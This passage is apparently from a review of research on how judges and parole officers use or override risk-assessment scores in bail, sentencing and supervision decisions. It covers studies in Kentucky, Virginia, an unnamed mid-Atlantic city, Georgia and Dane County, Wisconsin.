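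According to Albright, a recommendation to release makes a failed release less bad for the judge, rather than making a needless detention worse. Either change can have exactly the same effect on the judge's decisions.

| | Cost of needless detention | Cost of failed release | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Penalty for wrongly rejecting "release" | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
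| Less blame for following "release" | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

Only the relative weight of the two errors affects the threshold, so the judge's choices can't show which of the last two rows applies. Reduced blame seems more plausible for bail, because a court rarely finds out that a particular detention was needless and so can rarely punish one.

In both cases, an observer who sees a threshold of 2/3 will infer a D:R ratio of 2:1, meaning that the judge considers needless detention twice as bad as a missed hearing. The same judge's decisions before the recommendation imply a ratio of 1:1. Preferences inferred with an algorithm present may therefore poorly predict a judge's decisions without it, and vice versa.

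Recommendations also create a problem for Rambachan's test, which assumes that characteristics such as a criminal record affect beliefs about risk but not error costs. In Kentucky, a defendant's record affects the score, the score determines the recommendation, and the recommendation may change the error costs. Suppose a judge releases defendants whose risk is below 2/3 when the tool recommends release, but below 1/2 when it recommends nothing. After hearing the details, the judge correctly estimates the risk at 0.60 for one group of moderate-risk defendants and 0.55 for one group of high-risk defendants. The judge releases the first group and sets bail for the second, so the released defendants are riskier than the detained ones.

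This judge could fail the test despite having accurate beliefs. Rambachan's method for comparing beliefs would also show the judge overreacting to the score by a factor of 2, because the odds at the thresholds are 2 and 1. Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing only defendants who got the same recommendation.

Whether the shift in thresholds is bad depends on whose weighting of errors should count. McLaughlin and Spiess assume in their basic model that the judge and the tool's designer weigh errors alike, so the shift makes decisions worse. They propose that the tool less often give the recommendation that is costly to reject, or give no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain. In Kentucky, the legislature wanted more leniency than the judges had been showing, so from its point of view a recommendation that changed their thresholds was working as intended.

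### The effect fades

*Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), by the law professor Megan Stevenson, covers a longer period in Kentucky than Albright's data, which end in mid-2013. According to The Intercept (2020), Stevenson found that release without money bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law, and rose more for defendants at low or moderate risk. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the increase had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," she said. Albright's estimate of 30% to 40% may therefore not describe what happened after mid-2013.

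Stevenson measured the combined effect of the 2011 changes, which included the recommendations and the requirement to consider risk levels. Kentucky also stopped using the 2011 checklist in mid-2013. It is therefore hard to say which part of the reform lost its influence.

The decline is hard to explain if judges were avoiding blame. If the recommendation offered the same protection in 2016 as in 2011, judges had just as much reason to follow it. Perhaps they learned that the public would blame them anyway. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, links the decline to weakening administrative support for the tool, which would suggest that judges had partly been responding to encouragement from court officials.

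### Sentencing scores in Virginia

Virginia uses risk scores for a different decision, sentencing after a felony conviction. In 1994, the state abolished parole and increased sentences for violent offenders. To free up prison beds, it also set a goal of keeping 25% of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison, and commissioned a risk score to select them.

The score came into use statewide in July 2002, for people convicted of drug offences, larceny or fraud. It covered only those with no violent convictions for whom the state's sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison. It predicted whether they would be convicted of another felony within three years, based on factors including age, gender, employment, marital status and criminal history. For low scorers, a ticked box on the front of the judge's worksheet recommended "alternative punishment", such as probation, but judges were free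 to disregard the recommendation.

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, first compared offenders just below the cutoff with those just above it. Those just below, who were recommended for an alternative punishment, were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Judges clearly responded to the recommendation, but fewer than half of the offenders who got it received an alternative punishment.

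This comparison can't show whether introducing the score made sentencing more lenient overall, because judges might have become harsher towards people above the cutoff. Stevenson and Doleac therefore compared offenders who were eligible for the score with those who weren't, before and after its introduction. This is weaker evidence than a randomized trial, but the state's detailed records of policy changes make it fairly credible. They found almost no overall change in incarceration or sentence length for nonviolent offenders, though sentences became longer for high scorers and shorter for low scorers.

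Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, as it should have if judges had moved prison time from safer people to riskier ones. They also found that judges seemed to use the score less over time, as in Kentucky, and suggest that judges did not find it useful.

Incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing, so the reason is probably not that prison made high-risk people more likely to offend later and cancelled out the crimes it had prevented. The score may have been too weak, since even the researchers' own prediction model explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending. Both scores could still separate many higher-risk offenders from lower-risk ones, but it is unclear how much of this judges already knew.

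Prosecutors also influenced these decisions. Almost nine in ten felony convictions came from guilty pleas, and prosecutors could see the score while they negotiated. Any preferences inferred from Virginia's sentences therefore partly reflect prosecutors' preferences.

### More than one legitimate aim

Stevenson and Doleac think much of the explanation lies in how judges treated young offenders. Young people reoffend more, so they get higher scores. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, because they consider young people less culpable. The researchers estimated how the score changed outcomes for offenders under 23 relative to older ones, and simulated what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation.

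| Change for young offenders relative to older ones | What happened | If judges had always complied |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of incarceration | up 4 points | up 15 points |
| Sentence length | up 12% | up 53% |

The score did put young people at a disadvantage, but judges prevented most of the increase by overriding it.

Such a judge can seem to disregard the tool. Suppose the tool recommends probation for anyone whose risk of reoffending is below 0.25. The judge knows each offender's risk exactly but thinks it is worse to imprison a 20-year-old by mistake than a 45-year-old, and so requires a higher risk before imprisoning the younger one.

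| Offender's age | Risk | Tool's cutoff implies | Judge's threshold | Judge's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.30 | prison | 0.35 | probation |
| 45 | 0.20 | probation | 0.15 | prison |

The judge departs from the tool both times and imprisons the lower-risk offender. Measured by risk alone, both decisions are mistakes, because swapping them would reduce expected reoffending without sending more people to prison. But the judge has good reason not to swap them, because the sentence is also supposed to reflect culpability. The published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), describes the departures as "suggestive of alternative objectives". It finds that following the tool strictly would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for young people.

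Stevenson and Doleac argue that earlier research, including the New York study by Kleinberg and colleagues, may have mistaken aims such as leniency towards young people for errors of prediction. This is a fair criticism of any comparison that treats needless detention as equally bad for everyone. It weakens Rambachan's results less, because almost as many New York judges failed his test when he allowed the weight judges give each kind of error to depend on the defendant's race and age. Leniency towards young people can't explain those failures unless it depends on finer age distinctions than over or under 25.

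Some of the leniency in Virginia could also come from mistaken beliefs. The prosecutors surveyed by Harrington and colleagues underestimated how much rearrest declines with age. Virginia's worksheet would not have corrected this error, because it ranked offenders without giving anyone's probability of reoffending. But mistaken beliefs are unlikely to be the whole explanation, given the long tradition of mercy towards young offenders.

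Other departures from the score are harder to defend. Judges were more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same scores. The researchers found no statewide effect on racial disparities, but disparities grew in the courts where the score seemed to have the most influence.

These differences between courts fit the findings of *Judging Risk*, in which Garrett and Monahan report that Virginia's judges varied greatly in their use of the score and disagreed about whether sentencing should involve risk assessment at all. The state average therefore combines judges who took the recommendation seriously with others who ignored it.

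### What judges say about using scores

The effects of Virginia's separate score for sex offenders are the state's best evidence that judges use scores as protection from blame. Incarceration rates and average sentences for rape fell after the score was introduced, even though a high score raises the upper end of the recommended sentence range by 50%, 100% or 300% and a low score leaves the range unchanged. Offenders just above a cutoff did get sentences 34% longer than those just below.

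Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political cover. They call this the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after an offender featured in political attack ads in the 1980s. Several judges told them that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than imprisoning someone who would not have reoffended. Alternatively, the score may have convinced judges that sex offenders were less dangerous than they had thought, but a ranking without probabilities seems unlikely to do that. The evidence is limited because sex offences made up only 3% of the felony cases.

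Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts in 2022 and 2023, asking more directly about their reasons. One, called Judge Hall in the study, admitted to using the score "as a justification to do something that a victim doesn't want us to do". If a victim wanted the defendant locked up, Judge Hall could point to the score and the law. Others feared appearing in the local newspaper if they released someone who then hurt somebody. When a score didn't support their decision, judges would say they had made it "despite" the score and give their own assessment.

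Judges also used scores to save time. Judge Brown normally wanted to know why a defendant had a high score before accepting it, but went straight to the number when in a hurry. Judge Williams found very high and very low scores much more useful than those in the middle. Neither habit has anything to do with blame. A judge who relies on the score for lack of time to read the file may weigh errors the same way as before but have less private information.

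When judges rejected scores, they usually said that the score was wrong for the case. Judge Garcia described rejecting the recommended strict conditions for a 62-year-old who was charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack cocaine and had a high score because of a long criminal record. In a hearing that Esthappan observed, the same judge detained a defendant with a low score because the charge involved a gun with an extended magazine, a factor the tool did not include.

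It isn't obvious which kind of override these are, even with the judge's own explanation. Judge Garcia may have correctly believed that old convictions are weak evidence of a 62-year-old's risk, or may have thought strict conditions were too harsh for such a small offence. The gun may have been useful private information about risk. It may also have made the judge care more about a possible mistake, or have seemed more predictive than it was. The interviews also can't show whether such overrides are accurate.

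The interviews provide some good evidence that some judges try to avoid blame. Judges have little reason to invent a motive that makes them look bad, so Judge Hall's admission is more credible than a claim to weigh every case carefully. But Esthappan chose the courts partly for convenience and relied mainly on what judges said about themselves, so we can't tell how common the motive is or how many decisions it changes.

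Esthappan concludes that judges use scores mainly to justify harsh decisions. Judge Hall's example and the results from Kentucky and from Virginia's sex offender cases are evidence against this. Both patterns could occur if releasing someone with a low score is safer for the judge's reputation and releasing someone with a high score is more dangerous. Esthappan also reports that judges face no political penalty for being harsher than the score suggests. This is another reason to think that recommendations to release work by reducing blame for failed releases, rather than by penalising needless detention.

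Blame avoidance therefore plausibly explains much of the extra leniency after a low score or a recommendation to release. It can't explain why Virginia's judges were lenient with young offenders who had high scores. If one of those offenders had later committed a serious crime, critics could have pointed to the high score on the worksheet, so a judge who cared only about avoiding blame would have sent them to prison.

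## Judges who override the algorithm in one mid-Atlantic city

Sentencing has several legitimate aims, so a Virginia judge may have good reasons unrelated to risk for overriding a score. Bail law allows fewer considerations, which makes it easier to check whether overrides are accurate. Angelova and colleagues checked this in a large mid-Atlantic city, one of the first places in the United States to give bail judges a risk score. By law, judges there may consider only whether a defendant will miss court or be rearrested before the case ends. The researchers count either outcome as misconduct.

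The data cover 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges between October 2016, when the city adopted a new version of its algorithm, and March 2020, when the pandemic interrupted its use. Unlike the New York judges, these judges received a score and a recommendation.

### What the judges read

For each defendant, the judge gets a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of rearrest. The scores come from a simple points system based on facts such as age, earlier arrests and convictions, and whether the defendant is on probation. The recommendation is to detain whenever the rearrest score is 6 and to release otherwise, often with regular phone calls or visits to a pretrial officer.

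The report also contains facts that the algorithm ignores, including the defendant's race, gender and address, and a detailed description of the charges. A pretrial officer can add warnings and advise the judge to depart from the algorithm, which happened in about 8% of cases. In one example, the algorithm recommended release with in-person visits for a homeless defendant charged with endangering children. The officer advised something harsher, citing signs of mental illness, a threat to others and an open case on similar charges.

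Judges usually decide from this report before the hearing, which takes place by video and lasts less than five minutes. The researchers could therefore read much of what would be private information in another court.

| Recommendation | Cases | Overrides | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 31,992 | 3,784 | 12% |
| Detain | 5,863 | 3,142 | 54% |
| All | 37,855 | 6,926 | 18% |

Judges overrode more than half of the recommendations to detain, but these were uncommon, so most overrides still went in the harsher direction.

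Some of these overrides depended on whether the defendant could pay bail as well as on the judge's decision. The study counts defendants as released if they paid bail and as detained if they could not. Judges had set money bail for 82% of the defendants who were released against a recommendation to detain.

The judges did respond to the algorithm. The release rate falls by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changes from release to detain. The rearrest score printed on the report also changes from 5 to 6 at that point, so that label may account for some of the drop, as in Kentucky.

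### Comparing at the same release rate

A judge may override the algorithm because they want to release more or fewer people than its designers did, or because they disagree about who is risky. Angelova and colleagues separate the two by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 75% of defendants, the comparison is with a rule that releases the 75% with the lowest scores. In symbols, if a judge releases a share r of defendants and a fraction M of them commit misconduct, the measure is

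M − A(r),

where A(r) is the misconduct rate among the share r with the lowest scores. A positive number means that the judge ranks defendants less accurately than the algorithm does.

Suppose an algorithm sorts 100 defendants into five groups of 20, from safest to riskiest. If everyone were released, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 people in these groups, in that order, would commit misconduct. The designers recommend detaining only the riskiest group, so their rule releases 80 people, of whom 10 (12.5%) commit misconduct. Three judges see comparable defendants.

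| | Released | Commit misconduct | Algorithm at the same release rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge F | 60 | 6 (10%) | 6 (10%) | 0 |
| Judge G | 60 | 9 (15%) | 6 (10%) | +5 points |
| Judge H | 80 | 8 (10%) | 10 (12.5%) | −2.5 points |

Judge F overrides 20 recommendations to release, but only because F is strict. F's misconduct rate is 10%, compared with 12.5% under the designers' rule, but the algorithm would also achieve 10% if it released only 60 people. Judge G is equally strict and worse at distinguishing defendants by risk. Judge H releases 20 more people than F with the same misconduct rate, and is the only one of the three who ranks defendants by risk better than the algorithm.

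Judge G does worse than the algorithm for any ratio of D to R, because the judge makes three more failed releases and three more needless detentions. The result of the New York comparison also holds for any ratio.

The comparison can't show how bad the judges consider misconduct either. The 62 judges' release rates ranged from about 70% to over 95%. A judge at the strict end may consider misconduct especially bad, or may overestimate everyone's risk.

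### What the algorithm would have achieved

The algorithm would release some people whom the judges jailed, so estimating A(r) involves the selective labels problem. Angelova and colleagues solve it by repeating the extrapolation used to measure discrimination in New York at each score cutoff.

For each cutoff score, they exclude defendants who score above it and extend the line through the judges' results to a release rate of 100% for the rest. At low cutoffs the line hardly needs extending, because usually at least one judge releases everyone who remains.

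Five of their nine estimates are shown here.

| Share of defendants the algorithm releases | Estimated misconduct rate |
|---|---|
| 69.4% | 11.5% |
| 79.9% | 13.0% |
| 84.5% (the cutoff in use) | 13.8% |
| 92.1% | 14.2% |
| 100% | 14.7% |

Linear interpolation gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at release rates between the estimates. For a judge who releases 82.2% of defendants, halfway between 79.9% and 84.5%, the algorithm's misconduct rate is 13.4%. If 15.8% of the defendants this judge releases commit misconduct, the judge does 2.4 percentage points worse than the algorithm.

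Unlike the Miami and Philadelphia study, the method doesn't assume that a lenient judge releases everyone a stricter judge would. That assumption would have been a poor one here, because it implies that more lenient judges should have higher misconduct rates, and misconduct did not rise with the release rate.

### Most judges do worse than the algorithm

On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates, an increase of about 15%. The researchers estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better.

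The estimates for individual judges are noisy because some judges heard at most a few hundred cases. Taken at face value, 76% of judges did worse than the algorithm. But noise spreads out the estimates, so some judges who did slightly worse than the algorithm appear to have done slightly better. The 90% figure comes from a correction for this noise, which relies on the assumption that the judges' true performance follows a bell curve. The correction gives an estimate of how many judges did better than the algorithm, but it can't reliably identify them.

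Luck does not fully explain the differences between judges. Each additional point by which a judge's misconduct rate exceeded the algorithm's in the first half of their cases predicted, on average, about 0.7 additional points in the second half.

The study estimates that 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. This estimate is much less robust than the comparison with the algorithm. Across the researchers' alternative versions of the analysis, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranges from 74% to 98%, but the share who did worse than random selection ranges from 14% to 92%.

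The random benchmark depends on a single estimate, that 14.7% of all defendants would commit misconduct if everyone were released. Among the 83% whom the judges released, the rate was 15.9%. These figures imply that only about 9% of the jailed defendants would have committed misconduct. That is hard to believe, because over 40% of them had the highest rearrest score, and released defendants with that score committed misconduct 29% of the time. If the true figure for all defendants were 16.6%, which is still within the 95% confidence interval, the rate for jailed defendants would be about 20%, and the judges as a group would have done better than chance.

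The researchers also note that if the city released everyone, the misconduct rate among released defendants would be lower than it is now. But by their estimates, the number who commit misconduct would rise from about 13.2 to 14.7 per 100 defendants, because more people would be free to do so. Releasing everyone would still be worthwhile unless misconduct is about ten times as bad as a needless detention, but this calculation relies on the same doubtful 14.7%.

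The comparison with the algorithm is more robust because, at most release rates, it mainly requires outcomes for lower-scoring defendants, and the judges released 88% of those whom the tool recommended for release. In one check, the researchers extended each line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the worst about everyone that judge had jailed. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Without the rota, best-case and worst-case assumptions about jailed defendants would put the share of judges who did worse anywhere from 0% to 98%.

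Because all the judges saw the score, the study can't show how well they would have decided without it. The score may have improved their decisions even though they still did worse than the algorithm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a laboratory experiment with this result, in which people who saw an algorithm's advice predicted better than people who didn't, but worse than the algorithm alone. The study's result also doesn't extend to every algorithm, because a randomised trial in Wisconsin found that a different pretrial score did worse than the judges.

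### What the better judges do differently

Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into 19 "high-skill" and 43 "low-skill" judges. The high-skill group includes every judge with more than a 10% chance of matching or beating the algorithm, so some of them probably did worse than it.

The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and at similar risk scores. They also gave similar weight to the facts that the algorithm uses. For example, both were much less likely to release people on probation or parole than the risk scores alone would suggest. Experience, political party, a law degree and time as a prosecutor didn't predict skill. Former police officers did worse than other judges. Their misconduct rates exceeded the algorithm's by about 2.5 percentage points more than other judges' rates did.

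Like Kleinberg and colleagues in New York, the researchers trained models to imitate the judges from the recorded facts alone. They built one model for each group of judges and compared its decisions with the judges' own. This separates the part of each group's performance that comes from its general habits from the part that comes from departures from them.

| Misconduct rate relative to the algorithm | High-skill judges | Low-skill judges |
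|---|---|---|
| Due to general habits | +0.2 points | +0.7 points |
| Due to departures from habit | −1.7 points | +2.8 points |
| Total | −1.5 points | +3.5 points |

The low-skill judges did worse than their imitation, as the New York judges had, but the high-skill judges did better than theirs. A result for a whole court can therefore hide a minority of judges who use private information well. Their advantage is probably overstated, because the researchers chose the high-skill group using the same outcomes they then used to measure its performance, so some judges will have qualified through luck.

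It is less clear what the high-skill judges know. The low-skill judges were more reluctant to release people with an out-of-state address, which the researchers say is a weak sign of risk. They put less weight than the high-skill judges on violent charges and the pretrial officer's warnings, which are better signs. These three differences are statistically significant, but the researchers tested 21, and about one would be expected to be significant by chance.

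Adding the extra facts from the reports to the researchers' imitation of the high-skill judges also explained little more of those judges' advantage, since the unexplained part shrank only from 1.74 to 1.67 points. If judges decide from the report, the rest of the advantage must come from details that the researchers did not code, such as the exact description of the charge, or from how the judges combine the facts.

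Another possibility is that some judges are better at preventing misconduct than at predicting it. At the same risk score, high-skill judges were 9 percentage points more likely to require drug or alcohol treatment and 13 points more likely to require supervision, while low-skill judges were 10 points more likely to set money bail. The method treats each defendant's behaviour after release as fixed. If treatment or supervision prevents misconduct, a judge who orders it will seem to have chosen safer defendants to release.

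### After a frightening case

The researchers have more direct evidence that irrelevant events affect judges' decisions. They examined what judges did after first hearing the case of someone arrested for a homicide or other serious violent felony while on pretrial release. A different judge had usually released that person, and such crimes are rare, so a judge can learn almost nothing from the case about the next defendant's risk.

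The release rate fell by 5.4 points over the judge's next four shifts, though it was back to normal by the fourth. The algorithm had recommended release for most of the additional people detained. The rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than one point for white defendants. It fell by 5.6 points among low-skill judges and not at all among high-skill judges, although the difference between the two groups of judges could be due to chance (p = 0.064).

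Angelova and colleagues think the judges briefly overestimated risk because a vivid example was fresh in their minds. Fear of blame could also explain why the judges were stricter for a short time, since a judge who has just seen a colleague's release go badly wrong may fear similar publicity. In that case, the event changed how bad a mistake seemed rather than the judge's beliefs about risk. Release decisions alone can't distinguish between these explanations, but under either one, the judge treated similar defendants differently for a reason that had nothing to do with them.

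The researchers also surveyed the judges, and 28 answered the relevant questions. High-skill judges were more likely to say that a defendant's mental health, substance abuse and finances mattered to them when setting money bail, and less likely to say that race did. With so few judges, this is only a hint about which private information might be useful.

### Whether the judges had other aims

All of this assumes that the judges try to release people in order of their risk of misconduct. In Rambachan's terms, the main comparison assumes that no characteristic affects the error costs. A judge who knowingly releases some riskier people out of mercy would look unskilled.

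The law forbids judges from showing such mercy in bail decisions, but they may not follow it perfectly. They may also care more about some kinds of misconduct than others. Angelova and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with different outcome measures.

| What counts as misconduct | Judges who do worse than the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Missed court or any rearrest | 90% |
| Missed court only | 76% |
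| Any rearrest only | 89% |
| Rearrest for violence only | 94% |
| All misconduct, weighted by its cost to society | 91% |

A special concern about violence can't explain the result, since the judges did even worse by that standard.

The researchers also repeated the comparison within groups defined by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge. They again matched the algorithm to the judge's release rate in each group, so being lenient towards everyone under 26, for instance, no longer counted against a judge. In every group, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

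A wish to treat races equally doesn't explain the result either. Among defendants who would have behaved the same way, about two-thirds of the judges released white defendants more often than non-white defendants, and by a wider margin than the algorithm would have. More accurate judges also tended to have smaller racial gaps.

These checks relax the assumption for only one recorded characteristic at a time. A judge who is lenient specifically toward young people on minor charges, or toward people caring for a sick relative, could still be wrongly classed as ranking defendants poorly by risk. But such unlawful preferences could explain the whole result only if most of the judges had them and they affected decisions within every group the researchers examined. Poor ranking is the simpler explanation for most of the gap, though perhaps not for every judge.

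### Following the algorithm more often

If most overrides make decisions worse, pressure to follow the algorithm might help. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied a natural source of this pressure, the contested elections that some bail judges have to win. Their online appendix describes data on 38,953 bail hearings from November 2016 to July 2019. Of the 55 judges, 17 were up for re-election in 2017.

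Shortly before the election, these 17 judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Soon afterward, they went back to their usual decisions. Over the whole period, they overrode the algorithm in 23% of cases, the same rate as their colleagues.

This fits McLaughlin and Spiess's model, in which a judge faces a penalty when a release against the tool's advice fails. An election raises that penalty, which lowers the judge's threshold for detention until the vote. The judges' beliefs need not have changed. If the campaign had taught them that the algorithm was right about these defendants, they would have had reason to keep following it after the election.

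Misconduct hardly changed despite the extra detentions. Angelova and colleagues conclude that public scrutiny of this kind does not lead judges to use algorithms more effectively. The result also gives some support to what judges told Esthappan about fearing bad publicity, and it doesn't depend on the judges' candour.

Following recommendations to release may be more useful. In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) compared judges who often follow such recommendations with judges who seldom do. Fifteen per cent of the judges followed them less than 40% of the time, and 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. Judges who overrode the tool often gave more weight than it did to criminal history and the seriousness of the charge. The judge's age, area and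 previous occupation helped to predict compliance, but the judges' observable characteristics left half of the variation unexplained.

Judges who followed the tool more often released more than three times as many defendants as those who followed it less, yet the defendants assigned to the two groups reoffended at the same rate. Racial disparities in detention were also smaller among the more compliant judges. Anwar and colleagues conclude that if the less compliant judges followed the tool more often, they could release more people without reducing public safety.

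That is a prediction about what would happen if judges changed their behaviour, but the RAND study compares different judges. Judges who willingly follow the tool may also be better at choosing conditions of release, so a reluctant judge ordered to follow it might not get the same results. The election study follows the same judges as the pressure on them rises and falls, so it is better evidence about the effects of pressure, but it covers only pressure towards detention.

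Neither study shows that compliance is a sign of skill. When a tool recommends release for most people, a judge who often follows it is mainly being lenient. In the mid-Atlantic city, the high-skill judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others. The RAND result is better understood as evidence that the stricter judges' extra detentions prevented little crime.

### Overrides by parole officers

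Harsher overrides seem to do better in parole supervision. In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) studied people released from prison in Georgia between 2013 and 2015. An algorithm scored each person from 1 to 10 and recommended standard supervision for scores up to 5, high supervision for 6 to 8 and specialised supervision for 9 and 10. Parole officers could choose a different level.

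The researchers used 8,352 cases with scores right next to a cutoff, where the recommended supervision level changes but the risk is similar. Officers chose stricter supervision than recommended in 1,254 cases and lighter supervision in 941.

| Officer's decision | Rearrested within three years |
|---|---|
| Followed the algorithm | 62% |
| Stricter than recommended | 55% |
| Lighter than recommended | 63% |

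After adjustment for recorded differences, stricter overrides were associated with 5 to 8 percentage points less reoffending, while lighter ones were associated with no significant difference. Assamidanov and Powell take this as evidence that officers' discretion is valuable. In their view, officers shift effort from people who don't need close supervision to people who do.

Reoffending is easier to observe on parole than at bail, because everyone on parole is free to reoffend. But the officer's decision can change whether someone reoffends. If strict supervision prevents crime, an officer who assigned it at random would also see less reoffending among the people supervised. So a low rearrest rate after a stricter override can't show that the officer was good at spotting risk.

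Assamidanov and Powell's study may not show that strict supervision works. Officers choose whom to supervise more closely, and the researchers argue that they choose people who are riskier than their scores suggest, which would make the true benefit larger than the estimate. But their data are also consistent with officers choosing less risky people, which would make the true benefit smaller. The people who got stricter supervision had more convictions for violence, but they were also slightly older and had fewer arrests for drug and property crimes. Officers who worry mainly about violence could therefore pick people who are less likely than others to be rearrested for any offense. The researchers say that parolees were assigned to officers at random, but this doesn't solve the problem, because their main analysis compares parolees who got an override with those who didn't, rather than lenient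 officers with strict ones.

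## Randomised trials of a pretrial risk score in Wisconsin and Utah

Courts in Wisconsin and Utah have randomised whether a judge sees a risk score. Both states used the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of American jurisdictions give to their judges. The philanthropic foundation Arnold Ventures paid researchers to develop it.

The PSA uses the defendant's age and eight items about the current charge and criminal record, but not race or gender. It calculates two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent crime. The calculation is the same everywhere, but each jurisdiction writes its own rule for turning the scores into a recommendation. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a draft of a paper published in 2023, describes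 the rule in Dane County, Wisconsin.

| Scores | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Both scores 4 or lower, no violence flag | no cash bail |
| Higher score is 5, no violence flag | small cash bail |
| Either score is 6, or violence flag | large cash bail |

The rule reflects how bad the county considers each kind of mistake, so a defendant with the same scores could get a different recommendation in another county.

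### One commissioner in Dane County

The Dane County trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. At a defendant's first hearing, a judicial officer called a commissioner received a PSA printout if the case number was even and nothing if it was odd. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence, so prosecutors couldn't influence them. The county was also speeding up hearings and starting to send text-message reminders. These reforms affected both groups in the trial, but they would have confused a comparison of cases before and after the PSA arrived.

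The commissioner chose between cash bail and a "signature bond", which lets the defendant go home without paying. Some defendants given cash bail paid it and went home, and some given signature bonds stayed in jail for other reasons, such as an immigration hold. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) reports that one commissioner, Jason Hanson, heard the overwhelming majority of the cases, so the trial is close to a study of one person's decisions.

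Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests from the early part of the trial. The percentages in the table are shares of all cases with or without the printout.

| Decision | PSA recommends signature bond | PSA recommends cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Without printout: signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 195 (20.7%) |
| Without printout: cash bail | 89 (9.4%) | 149 (15.8%) |
| With printout: signature bond | 543 (57.3%) | 162 (17.1%) |
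| With printout: cash bail | 70 (7.4%) | 173 (18.2%) |

The decisions matched the PSA's recommendations in about 70% of cases even without the printout, so most of the agreement was not a response to the PSA. Providing the printout raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0).

The printout changed who got cash bail but hardly changed how many people did. Among defendants for whom the PSA recommended cash bail, the share who got a signature bond fell from 57% without the printout to 48% with it. Among those for whom it recommended a signature bond, the share who got cash bail fell from 15% to 11%. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the overall rate of cash bail was 25.2% without the printout and 25.6% with it. Greiner and colleagues also found that bail types and amounts varied less in cases with a printout, so the PSA seems to have made decisions more consistent.

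Hanson called the PSA "the best tool I have". He looked first at the score for missing court, because Wisconsin law limits bail to the amount needed to bring the defendant back. He paid less attention to the recommendation, which he suspected came from a debate about community standards rather than from evidence. He was therefore more willing to accept the PSA's predictions than the county's view of how to act on them. He also said that, with experience, he could partly guess the scores in cases without a printout. If his guesses were good, the trial understates how much the PSA influenced him.

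### A difference between two unknown error rates

Because of the selective labels problem, the number of needless cash bails is unknown both with and without the printout. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that randomisation still reveals the difference between the two numbers.

Suppose each group has 100 cases. Because the groups were formed at random, about the same number of defendants in each would come to court if released on a signature bond. Call this unknown number N.

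| | Without printout | With printout |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, came to court | 60 | 62 |
| Signature bond, missed court | 15 | 12 |
| Cash bail | 25 | 26 |
| Needless cash bail | N − 60 | N − 62 |
| Total errors | N − 45 | N − 50 |

The printout prevents five errors per 100 cases, whatever N is. If N is 80, the totals are 35 and 30, and if N is 70, they are 25 and 20. Every additional defendant who goes home and comes to court is one fewer needless cash bail. If D is now the cost of a needless cash bail and R the cost of a signature bond that ends in a missed hearing, the printout changes the total cost by

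R × (change in failed releases) − D × (change in successful releases).

The records show both changes, so an evaluator who chooses D and R can work out whether the printout helped.

This method assumes that the printout affects defendants' behaviour only through the bail decision, which was not strictly true in Dane County. Commissioners and lawyers discussed the scores aloud in front of the defendant. The office that supervised released defendants also generally followed the PSA's suggested level of supervision when there was a printout, and used its own judgment when there wasn't. Closer supervision could change how someone with a signature bond behaves.

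Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the total number of errors or in either kind of error, whether they counted missed hearings, new crimes or new violent crimes. They also found no clear improvement for men, women, white defendants or non-white defendants. Using almost the same data, Imai and colleagues had found what they called only suggestive evidence that the PSA made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for high-risk men.

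The final report on the full trial, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), also found that the PSA changed decisions without improving results. Among defendants who scored 5 for new crime, 45% got a signature bond with the printout and 58% without it. Among all defendants, 28% of those with a printout were accused of a new crime before their case ended, compared with 27% of those without. Missed hearings, violent crime, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either. Hanson had told the researchers earlier that he would be "astonished" by such a result.

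Danser and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is that the PSA predicted risk poorly in Dane County, where defendants with high scores for missing court missed court only slightly more often than those with low scores. The PSA may predict risk better elsewhere. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA research* summarises a study of Pierce County in which each additional point on the new-crime score was associated with a 31% higher probability of a new crime.

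The other explanation is that cash bail did little. The researchers estimate that it changes the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants. If the PSA changed the bail decision for six defendants in every 100, and one in 20 of those six responds to bail, the PSA would change the behaviour of 0.3 defendants per 100, which is far too few to notice.

### What the algorithm would have done alone

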